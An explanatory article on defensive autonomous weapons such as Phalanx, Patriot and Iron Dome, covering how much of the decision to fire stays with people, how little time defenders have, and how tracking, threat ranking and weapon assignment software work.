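# Defensive autonomous weapons and the human decision to fire

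## What defensive autonomous weapons are, and where people stand in the decision to fire

A defensive autonomous weapon protects a ship, vehicle, base or city. Once a person has switched it on, it can select an incoming target and shoot at it without a further order. Navies use such weapons as a last defense against anti-ship missiles, and armies mount them on tanks and around bases. They exist because some attacks arrive too fast for a person to study and approve each shot. People still decide what the weapon may treat as a threat, when to put it into its automatic setting, and whether to interrupt it. How much of the decision to fire stays with them depends on the weapon, its setting and what is approaching.

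### One engagement, step by step

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer, and US Navy ships have carried it since 1980. The naval reference site NavWeaps describes how a loaded Phalanx in automatic mode responds to an approaching anti-ship missile.

A search radar turning 90 times a minute picks up the missile at about 10 nautical miles. The software opens a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and identity. It checks the track against a few stored criteria, such as whether the object is closing on the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. If the track qualifies, the software ranks it against anything else in the air. At about 5 miles a second radar locks on. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The second radar follows both the bullets and the missile, and the mount corrects its aim until the bullets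 meet the missile. Firing stops when the missile disappears from the radar, or when it changes speed and direction so abruptly that its airframe must have broken up. The gun then turns to the next threat.

The crew loads the magazine, chooses the automatic mode and accepts or changes the speed limits beforehand, and nobody pulls a trigger at any point.

Other defensive systems go through the same steps (detect, track, identify, evaluate, assign, fire, assess), though people may perform some of them. Identifying means determining what an object is, and evaluating means ranking tracked objects by how likely and how soon they are to do harm. The engagement itself starts when the system or its operator assigns a weapon to a target, and it ends with the check on whether the shot worked. Phalanx does unusually little identification. It ignores IFF (identification friend or foe), the coded radio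 reply by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and infers a threat from movement alone. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on Phalanx, lists everything from search to kill assessment among the functions the gun performs by itself.

The Phalanx gun has been used in combat. On 30 January 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. A defence official later confirmed that the ship had used its Phalanx when the missile was less than a nautical mile away, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The official would not discuss why longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first, and Navy Times did not report which mode the gun was in. The incident shows how late such a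 gun may have to act, but it does not prove that the software made the final decision to fire.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle that runs from detecting a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it fires and nobody can stop it.

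A human can be in the loop, deciding whether to fire, and still depend on a machine for all information about the target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a pilot firing at another aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the target and has only radar data, altitude, airspeed and identification friend or foe (IFF) replies that a computer has put together.

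A supervisor may step in too late to stop a particular shot. Scharre and Horowitz accept that an operator on the loop may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down before the next one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, went further in 2013, arguing that the human is in practice out of the loop when the machine decides far faster than its supervisor can follow.

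The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies the weapons instead of the operator's position:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end its engagements.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

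The definitions above come from the 2023 text of the directive. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, as US senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary.

In-the-loop weapons correspond roughly to the semi-autonomous class and on-the-loop weapons to the operator-supervised one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The match is inexact because operator-supervised systems are a subset of autonomous ones, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense even while a sailor watches it. The directive has no separate name for a weapon that nobody can stop, which is what many people mean by "autonomous weapon".

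The semi-autonomous class is also wider than a strict reading of "in the loop" would suggest. It includes homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, as long as the crew fire them so that the seeker will probably find only the intended target. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. By the same reasoning, a defensive weapon is arguably still semi-autonomous when the operator approves fire at one salvo of missiles. It is no longer semi-autonomous if the approval covers any anti-ship missile that appears in the next hour.

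Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars by homing in on their signals. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, while the Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. The HARM is useless unless its crew already know of a particular radar to fire it at, but the Harpy's crew send it to look for any radar of the right kind within a wide area. The two weapons belong to different classes mainly because of how long and how widely they search, rather than how sophisticated their seekers are.

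### The same hardware in two classes

Many defensive systems can switch between classes. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that air defence systems have both an in-the-loop and an on-the-loop mode. They assume that close-in guns, as a last line of defence, normally run on the loop. The choice of mode for a longer-range system such as Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence battery, depends on the threat and the circumstances. They also warn that public information on the rules for using these modes is too scarce to compare them in detail.

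The Pentagon's directive does not quite settle how to classify a Patriot battery in its manual setting. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets alone, and as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. The battery seems to meet both definitions, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on how it is meant to be used. For official approval, the directive groups weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes with the autonomous ones, which is sensible because a crew can change the setting quickly.

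Just Security gives a newer example, the Altius drone. Its American maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. If so, users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence is the executive's description of company practice, which an outsider could not confirm by examining the drone because the restriction is partly procedural.

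A setting can also prevent the weapon from firing at all. When Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. Deciding whether to activate the weapon is therefore also a decision about force, and leaving it inactive carries risk.

### From homing torpedoes to Patriot

Torpedoes were the first weapons to steer themselves to a target. In the Second World War, German submarines fired the Zaunkönig, or Wren, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already chosen the ship, so in today's terms the Wren was semi-autonomous.

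Automatic air defence dates from the same war. Boulanin and Verbruggen identify the Mark 56, a fire-control system from Bell Laboratories and a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the first example. They judge that the underlying technology has not fundamentally changed since. A radar finds and follows the target, and a computer works out where to shoot. Performance has improved enormously, but the basic design does not require machine learning. The Mark 56 tracked crewed aircraft, so automated air defence included crewed targets from the start.

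In 1975 the US Army brought Safeguard into service in North Dakota. The system used radars, computers and nuclear-armed interceptors (missiles fired to destroy an incoming threat) to defend against ballistic missile warheads. The Army shut most of it down within months. At sea, the push for missile defences came after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles in October 1967. According to NavWeaps, fleet air defence had until then focused on crewed aircraft, and warships had no protection against the fast, low-flying missiles that small states could now buy. The US Navy tested a prototype of the Phalanx gun in 1973 and installed the first production guns on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

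Aegis followed in 1983. It links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and can hit targets at much longer range than a gun. The US Army fielded Patriot on land in the same decade. Active protection systems defend tanks by detecting an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and firing at it or jamming it; the earliest in SIPRI's data dates from 1978. In 2005 the US Army began using a land version of the Phalanx, called C-RAM, to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Its ammunition destroys itself in flight so that live rounds don't fall on the people the gun is protecting.

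### How many countries have them

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing supervised defensive systems. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and that 63 of them had more than one type.

The SIPRI figure is about three times the 2015 figure because the two sources count differently, not because ownership tripled in two years. The 2015 list rests on selected examples, while the SIPRI dataset covers a much broader range of air defences, going back to the Soviet S-75 of 1957, and its map of owners includes "semi-automatic" systems. Neither figure shows how many armed forces use an automatic mode, or how often, and both are getting old. They support only the conclusion that by the mid-2010s these weapons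 were ordinary military equipment, owned by many more than a handful of rich states. Active protection systems were much rarer, and SIPRI's data lists nine countries that produced them.

### What the weapon shoots at

The table separates targets by who is likely to die when the system works as intended. Scharre and Horowitz offered the reassurance that the supervised systems they counted target objects ("missiles, rockets or aircraft"), not people. The Pentagon directive likewise has a category of "materiel targets". Separating objects from people is fair for some purposes, since a radar can tell an aircraft from a flock of birds more easily than any sensor can tell a soldier from a farmer. But a fighter aircraft usually has a pilot in it, and an argument for shooting down a missile automatically does not obviously justify killing the pilot.

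| Target | People the shot is likely to kill | Defensive systems that engage it |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions: missiles, rockets, shells, torpedoes | None aboard | Phalanx, C-RAM, Patriot, tank protection systems |
| Uncrewed vehicles: drones, robot boats | None aboard | Current Phalanx model (against drones) |
| Crewed aircraft or vessels | Pilot, crew, any passengers | Patriot, Aegis; Phalanx against aircraft and fast boats |
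| People on the ground | The targets themselves | Robotic sentry guns |

One weapon can appear in several rows. The Phalanx at sea can engage small attack craft as well as missiles, while C-RAM on land engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. The last row has few entries, and some are doubtful. For example, Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed on whether a South Korean sentry gun could fire at people under human supervision alone or needed a person's approval each time.

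The rows describe what the operator intends to hit. A system that mistakes an airliner for a missile will treat it as a top-row target, regardless of what the people who chose the setting intended. Falling debris puts bystanders at risk in every row.

### What "defensive" can mean

People call a weapon defensive because of its purpose (it protects something), its target (a weapon already on its way), or its location (on or beside the thing it protects). All three apply to a Phalanx firing at a cruise missile, which is probably why it is the standard example. In other cases, only some of them apply.

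A sentry gun on a border guards home ground, but its targets are people, who may or may not be attacking. Under the Pentagon directive, a weapon can count as defending an installation even when it is somewhere else and connected by a network. A long-range weapon can also defend from a distance, or attack from home. Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage targets up to 250 kilometres away, so a battery near a frontier could shoot down aircraft deep inside a neighbour's airspace without leaving its own country. Depending on the war, this could protect a city or support an invasion.

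The encapsulated torpedo mine is even harder to classify. It sits in the sea until a vessel passes, then opens and releases a torpedo, which homes in on the vessel with no person in or on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2. A navy could lay such mines off its own harbour to keep attackers out, or off an enemy's harbour to trap the ships inside. In both cases, the vessel that triggers the mine will probably have a crew.

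## How many seconds a defender has

The usual reason given for letting a weapon such as the Phalanx fire by itself is that nobody has time to approve the shot. For a ship facing a low-flying missile, we can check this by calculating the time available for the decision. This is the time between the radar first detecting the missile and the last useful moment to fire, minus the time the equipment needs to operate.

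### The radar horizon

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is quite close. It comes into view at a distance of about

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius and a correction for the atmosphere, which bends the beam slightly towards the ground. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, makes the correction by multiplying the radius by four thirds.

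For a hypothetical ship with an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. The final stage of the Russian "Sizzler" flies at a similar height, about 20 feet above the sea, and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, according to RANE's *United States* (2008), an analysis of supersonic anti-ship missiles. Its speed is therefore roughly 800 to 900 metres a second, depending on whether the miles are statute or nautical.

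Raising the antenna from 20 to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres to the range, because the formula takes the square root of the height. The 27.6 kilometres is close to a best case, since a small missile may not reflect enough signal to be detected at that distance. A layer of humid air over the sea can also shift the detection range by several kilometres.

### One shot or two

We assume that the equipment takes 6 seconds to detect and track the missile, and that the ship's interceptors average 900 metres a second. We also assume that the last acceptable intercept is 5 kilometres out, since wreckage from a closer one might hit the ship.

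Six seconds is in line with published figures. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists response times of 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 6 for the French Crotale missile system and 4 to 6 for the Russian Pantsir. The catalogue draws on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Watts and Bode warn that they cannot be sure of any system's exact capabilities.

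At 850 metres a second, the missile takes 26.6 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5-kilometre line. An interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to reach that line, so it must leave the ship 21 seconds after the missile appears. Detection and tracking take 6 of those seconds, which leaves about 15 for a person to decide. That is short, but a trained officer already watching the screen could plausibly approve one shot.

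Now suppose the captain wants to check whether the first interceptor hit the missile and fire again if it missed, which missile defenders call shoot-look-shoot. The second interceptor must still leave by 21 seconds. If checking the result takes 2 seconds, the first interceptor has to reach the missile by 19 seconds, when the missile is 11.4 kilometres away. Flying that far takes 12.7 seconds, so the first interceptor must leave 6.3 seconds after the missile appears. The equipment finishes tracking the missile only about 0.3 seconds before that, so the person has about 0.3 seconds to decide. There is also no time for anyone to approve the second shot separately, so one approval would have to cover both.

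| Missile speed | Horizon to impact | Time to decide, one shot | Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (subsonic) | 92 s | 64 s | 54 s |
| 850 m/s (about Mach 2.5) | 32 s | 15 s | 0.3 s |
| 1,020 m/s (Mach 3) | 27 s | 11 s | None: 5.5 s too late even for a machine |

An increase in speed from 300 to 850 metres a second causes the largest loss of time, 49 seconds, but still leaves enough for a human decision. Allowing time for a second shot removes the last 15 seconds.

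A captain has good reason to want a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, a ship that fires once at each missile lets through 30% of them, and a ship that can try twice lets through 9%. The captain could get the same odds by firing two interceptors together, and would keep the 15 seconds. But this uses more ammunition, because the ship fires two interceptors at every missile, including those the first would have destroyed. The American Physical Society, in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), adds that extra shots help only if they fail for independent reasons. Two interceptors with the same design flaw will probably both miss.

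The time available for a human decision depends partly on the equipment a navy buys. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) used a reaction time of 8 seconds for a hypothetical air defence system. With that reaction time, even a fully automatic ship would not have time for a second shot at the 850-metre-a-second missile. With interceptors twice as fast, the officer would have almost 11 seconds to decide and the ship could still shoot twice.

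Even with automated firing, the ship in this example cannot fire one useful shot at a missile travelling faster than about 1,950 metres a second. The US Navy has said that low-flying missiles may give as little as 10 seconds between the horizon and impact, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast*, a blog post on hypersonic weapons. A missile would have to fly at about Mach 8 to cover 27.6 kilometres in that time. Taking the officer out of the decision would not save the ship from such a missile, and it would need earlier warning or a different weapon.

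### When several missiles arrive together

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising anti-ship missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost simultaneously.

In the simplest model, one officer approves targets one at a time. Suppose each approval takes 10 seconds. If subsonic missiles appear together, the officer can approve six in the 64 seconds given in the table, and the seventh approval comes too late. If they appear 5 seconds apart, the officer falls another 5 seconds behind with each missile, and the twelfth approval comes too late. Against missiles flying at 850 metres a second, the officer has time to approve only one.

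The officer could approve the whole group at once. That solves the problem for slow missiles but not always for fast ones, because a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at a time, and some incoming missiles may have to wait. Ousborne named the shortage of guidance channels as a weakness of many frigates and destroyers. Watts and Bode list four simultaneous engagements for the Pantsir and six for the Russian naval system Kashtan-M.

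Give the imaginary ship four channels, each busy until its interceptor reaches the target, and send eight missiles at 850 metres a second:

- **Automatic fire.** Four interceptors leave at 6 seconds and meet their targets at about 19 seconds. The channels are free again before the 21-second deadline, so the ship can also fire at the other four.
- **One approval for all eight, taking 10 seconds.** The first four interceptors leave at 16 seconds and meet their targets at 24 seconds. The deadline has passed, and the ship never fires at the other four.

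To fire at all eight, the officer would have to approve the group within about 4 seconds. Real systems are more flexible, since some interceptors need guidance only near the end of their flight, and a ship may also have guns and jammers. Still, a commander might choose automatic fire because time is so short, even with a person ready at the console. Ousborne's remedy was for operators to set rules in advance instead of trying to react in real time, which moves the human decision to before the attack.

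### Other threats

The time available varies enormously between threats. In the table below, figures without a named source are illustrative sums at a constant speed.

| Threat | Time available | What it leaves a person |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a tank | 0.3 s from 100 m away, at 300 m/s | Nothing |
| Artillery rocket | 20 s from 6 km away, at 300 m/s; the German MANTIS gun needs 4–5 s to respond (Watts and Bode) | Seconds |
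| Short-range ballistic missile | About 4 min of flight over 300 km | A minute or two, with early warning |
| Intercontinental missile, boost phase | 3–5 min (American Physical Society) | Nothing, in most designs |
| Intercontinental missile, mid-course | 20–30 min (American Physical Society) | Minutes |
| Slow attack drone | Over 3 min from 10 km away, at 50 m/s | Minutes |
| Torpedo | Over 3 min from 5 km away, at 50 knots | Minutes, or seconds if the crew hear it late |
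| Aircraft beyond visual range | About 17 min to cross the 250 km reach of an S-400, at 250 m/s | Minutes, unless it fires first |

Tanks are the clearest case for automatic fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. To stop one fired from within 10 metres, the system has to react in 0.0005 seconds. A person needs about 0.25 seconds just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew can switch the system on or off, but they cannot intervene in individual shots.

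The time a defender has against a drone or torpedo depends largely on when the defender detects it. By the horizon formula, a drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres comes into view of the ship's radar almost 60 kilometres away, about 20 minutes before it arrives. If the radar picks up a small drone only at 10 kilometres, the defender has a little over three minutes. An officer will usually have time to think about a single drone or torpedo, but a large group of drones would again create a queue of targets.

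Aircraft at high altitude come over the horizon hundreds of kilometres away. A pilot can also answer a radio call or turn back, so the defender may use the extra minutes to learn things it could not learn from a missile. The defender has less time if the aircraft carries long-range missiles, because it then has to act before the aircraft launches them. Two fighters flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each close an 80-kilometre gap in just over two minutes.

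### The price of thirty seconds

The boost phase is the first few minutes of a ballistic missile's flight, while its engines burn. An interceptor needs nearly all of that time to reach the missile, which leaves little for a decision. The American Physical Society's study group modelled North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. Sensors would need about 45 seconds from launch to determine where to send an interceptor. In the most favourable case for a defence based in orbit, the interceptor must arrive within 165 seconds of launch, so it has 120 seconds to fly.

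Giving someone 30 seconds to decide takes away a quarter of that flying time. The number of interceptors needed rises by much more, because the area each one can guard shrinks with the square of its reach. The study group estimated that a defence against a single Hwasong-18 would need at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors if they fired almost automatically, and at least 3,600 if somebody had 30 seconds to decide. Ten missiles launched together would raise those numbers to about 16,000 and 36,000. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, so a 30-second delay has less effect, raising the number needed against a single missile from about 400 to 500.

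These numbers bear on a current proposal, Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It calls for boost-phase interceptors in orbit (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Lamb, who chaired the physicists' study group, argues in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) that a defence would usually need at least the 30 seconds of decision time just to establish that a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack path. If so, removing that time to save interceptors would also remove the check on what the rocket is. Lamb warns that so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake.

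After the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives an officer time to decide, but the officer may not learn much by waiting. The warhead can travel among decoys and debris. The American interceptor's sensors detect these objects only about a minute before impact, and the objects appear as points of light until the last few seconds. The United States has never tested its current system in shoot-look-shoot, which means firing, checking for a hit, and firing again after a miss. Instead, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. With 44 interceptors, they could engage at most 11 objects.

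### Buying time with earlier warning

A defender can also gain time by using a radar aircraft. At 9,000 metres, the aircraft has a horizon of about 400 kilometres against the same missile at 5 metres. At 850 metres a second, the missile takes nearly 8 minutes to cover that distance, compared with 32 seconds from the ship's own horizon. The aircraft has to be in the air and in the right place, and its radar has to be powerful enough to pick out a small object against the waves. Many radars are not. To fire earlier, the ship also needs interceptors that it can guide to a target its own radar cannot see. Without them, the officers can still use the warning to decide whether the track is hostile before the missile comes over the ship's horizon.

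Satellites do the same for ballistic missiles. Together with radars near the launch site, their infrared sensors can report a launch within a minute. That leaves a mid-course defence most of the half-hour flight, and it may leave a city 300 kilometres from the launcher three minutes out of four. It helps a boost-phase defence much less, because its 45-second figure is already based on modern sensors. The physicists think better sensors and machine learning might shorten that delay, but nobody has worked out by how much. A tank crew gains almost nothing, because the rocket may be fired by a person behind a wall 100 metres away.

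## How the machine decides what is hostile

In the earlier example, the ship's computers took 6 seconds to detect a missile's faint radio echo and turn it into a track. They then had to label the track hostile, friendly or unknown. Manufacturers keep the details of this software secret, as Roux and van Vuuren (2007) point out in their review of the field, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, but the general methods are public.

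### From echo to track

A radar receiver picks up random noise as well as echoes, so the software ignores any signal below a set strength, the detection threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections, in which noise is mistaken for an object, but it also hides small or distant objects, because an object twice as far away returns only a sixteenth of the echo. If a radar checks a million small patches of sky on each rotation, the threshold has to be roughly 14 times the average noise power to keep false detections down to about one per rotation.

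*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) models how noise can make a sensor miss a small drone. By its formula, the sensor misses half of the drones whose signal is exactly at the detection threshold, 16% of those whose signal is one standard deviation of noise above it, and 2% of those two standard deviations above.

A single detection could be noise, so the software usually waits for several that fit a single path, for example three in five rotations of the radar. With a radar that turns 90 times a minute, as the Phalanx's does, three detections take at least 1.3 seconds. A missile flying at 850 metres a second covers more than a kilometre in that time.

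To follow the object, the software predicts where it will be at the next detection, measures where it actually is, and settles on a position in between. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, it is the squared error of the prediction divided by the sum of the squared errors of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the prediction puts a missile at 10,000 metres, with a typical error of 30 metres, and the radar measures 9,940 metres, with a typical error of 40 metres. K is then 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600), or 0.36, and the new estimate is 9,978 metres. Its typical error is 24 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. A real filter does this for position and speed in three dimensions at once.

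The filter works well while the object moves roughly as predicted. If two aircraft cross paths, the software may assign the next detection to the wrong one, and a friendly aircraft can take over a hostile label. Aircraft in close formation may look like one object, and *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) treats them as a single threat. A track may also correspond to no real object. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army engineering psychologist, describes a false ballistic missile track caused by radar interference.

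Most ships and batteries have several sensors, each with its own tracks, and fusion software merges the tracks that seem to belong to the same object. A radar that measures distance well and a camera that measures direction well give a better position together than either does alone. But if the software merges the tracks of two different aircraft, the merged track is wrong even if every sensor worked. Roux and van Vuuren quote a warning that a badly chosen fusion method can make a system perform worse than its worst sensor.

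### From track to label

The system can now send an IFF query, which the transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, unless the enemy has obtained the codes. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder is damaged or its crew loaded the wrong code. Airliners answer a separate civilian query, but their reply is unencrypted, so an attacker could imitate it.

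The software can also compare the track with air corridors and flight plans. This check can wrongly flag an airliner that leaves its corridor to avoid a thunderstorm and miss an attacker that flies along the corridor. Watts and Bode quote a sales manager at Thales, the maker of the Crotale missile system, who said that radar shows only whether an object is following its flight plan, while an infrared camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales was selling the camera, but radar does have this limitation.

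Speed, height and trajectory narrow the possibilities further. A ballistic missile climbs far above any aircraft and then falls along an arc. Few things other than an anti-ship missile fly 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second. Between these extremes the categories overlap, because a cruise missile and a small jet can fly at the same height and speed.

In the ground-based system that Roux and van Vuuren describe, an operator called the air picture manager sees the IFF results and airspace rules and can change a track's label. Typically only hostile and unknown tracks go on to the next stage, where the software treats both as threats, so an aircraft that merely fails to identify itself goes on the same list as an attacker.

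### Ranking the threats

Threat evaluation starts with geometry. If an object keeps its course and speed, the software can work out its closest point of approach, which is the nearest it will come to the ship, and how soon it will get there. An aircraft 20 kilometres east and 5 kilometres north of a ship, flying due west at 250 metres a second, will pass 5 kilometres from the ship in 80 seconds. A second aircraft, 30 kilometres away and flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, will arrive in 100 seconds. Although the second looks more dangerous, the first could reach the ship sooner. If it turned just 14 degrees, it would be heading straight for the ship and would arrive in 82 seconds.

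A defence that protects several places also has to take into account which one the object is approaching and how much that place matters. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) pairs each threat with the sites it could be heading for, divides distance by speed to get the time to each, and weights the result by the site's priority. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) turns a track's motion into a threat value between 0 and 1. Because the position and speed are uncertain, the method can give a spread of possible threat values as well as a single number.

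Motion is weak evidence of intent, which Roux and van Vuuren call harder to assess than capability and often very subjective. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) gives a cargo aircraft that is very close and intends to attack a much higher threat value than a distant Su-27 fighter. Roux and van Vuuren's own 2008 design leaves out transport aircraft on the grounds that they pose no direct threat, so it could omit an aircraft that the 2026 method ranks near the top. The 2026 method handles the cargo aircraft better, but only if someone or something has already established that its crew intends to attack.

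### Assigning the weapons

The next step is to decide how many interceptors to fire at each threat. Engineers usually treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to minimise the expected value lost:

Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i is a threat, and Vᵢ is the value of whatever it will destroy if it gets through.
- j is a type of weapon, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of that type stops threat i.
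- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type j fired at threat i. It has to be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock.
- Π multiplies the chances that each shot misses, which gives the chance that the threat survives them all. Σ adds up the expected losses from all the threats.

The multiplication assumes that shots fail independently. Suppose missile A is heading for something worth 100 and missile B for something worth 20. The defender has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping either missile.

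| Interceptors fired at A | Interceptors fired at B | Expected value lost | Chance of stopping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 × 0.09 + 20 = 29 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.3 = 36 | 49% |
| 0 | 2 | 100 + 20 × 0.09 = 101.8 | 0% |

The best answer by this measure is to fire both interceptors at A and let B through, unless B's target is worth more than 30. The answer also depends on the goal. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, considers maximising the chance of hitting every missile, which here means firing one interceptor at each. Norkin's models can also set a minimum chance of stopping each threat. Requiring at least a 70% chance against B would again force the defender to split the interceptors. So the people who choose the values and the goal may decide, before they see a particular attack, which places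 the software will leave undefended.

Anyone can check every way of assigning weapons to two missiles by hand, but with hundreds of missiles the number of combinations is enormous. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to solve the problem in its original form at several tens of minutes or more for 200 weapons and 200 targets. Recent methods reformulate the problem and can solve cases with more than 10,000 targets and weapons. Those cases have a fixed list of threats, but new threats keep appearing in a real attack, so Pytlak and colleagues solve the problem again as the list changes. A simpler method that needs much less computing is to go down the ranked list and give each threat the best weapon still available.

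None of these formulas includes the chance that a track is harmless. By this stage, the software treats every track on the list as a threat. If an airliner has been mislabeled as a threat, the software calculates an efficient way to shoot it down.

### Iron Dome and the impact point

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets and shells, avoids much of the guesswork about intent. An unguided rocket cannot turn once its motor has burned out, so its track shows roughly where it will land. Without air resistance, a rocket at a height of 3,000 metres, climbing at 100 metres a second and moving forward at 250, would land about 37 seconds later and 9.2 kilometres away. An error of 5 metres a second in the forward speed would move the predicted impact point by about 185 metres. Further radar measurements reduce the error as the rocket flies.

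The software compares the predicted impact point with a map of protected areas and safe impact areas, according to *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, a trade press article in Defense Update. No interceptor is launched at a rocket heading for open ground. If a rocket is heading for a protected area, the software evaluates more than 800 possible intercepts within a few seconds, taking into account no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.

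This saves many interceptors. *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Gaza's armed groups fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in the 2014 war, and that the system identified around 800 as threatening populated areas and shot down 735. CSIS puts the price of an interceptor at $40,000 to $50,000, so firing one at each of the other 3,700 would have cost roughly $150 million to $185 million. The success rate of about 90% covers only the rockets that Iron Dome tried to hit, not any that the software wrongly judged harmless.

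The method works because the rocket cannot change course. A drone or guided missile can, so its present path predicts much less reliably where it will strike. A trajectory also does not show who fired the projectile. Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 an Israeli interceptor was launched at a "false target" near Gaza that turned out to be the Israeli army's own fire. The same outlet's *Interceptor mistaenly launched in response to IDF artillery fire* (2026) reports a mistaken launch at Israeli artillery fire on 28 July.

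### Written rules and learned classifiers

Engineers can write all the checks above as explicit rules. For example, a rule might label a track hostile if it is closing faster than a set speed, is outside every air corridor and gives no IFF reply. After a mistake, an investigator can find the rule that caused it. Rules work well when a few measurements separate the categories, as they do for a sea-skimming missile, but badly when programmers cannot list every situation in advance.

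A learned classifier gets its criteria from examples. Engineers show it thousands of labelled recordings, and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. This suits patterns that people can recognise but can hardly put into rules:

- **Images.** A classifier can tell a bird from a drone by its outline, as long as fog, glare or distance does not hide the outline.
- **Radar.** Spinning rotor blades and flapping wings shift the frequency of an echo in different ways. The differences are faint and easily lost in noise.
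- **Sound.** Microphones can pick up a drone's engine behind a hill, where radar cannot reach. But sound takes 10 seconds to travel 3.4 kilometres, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves half a kilometre in that time.

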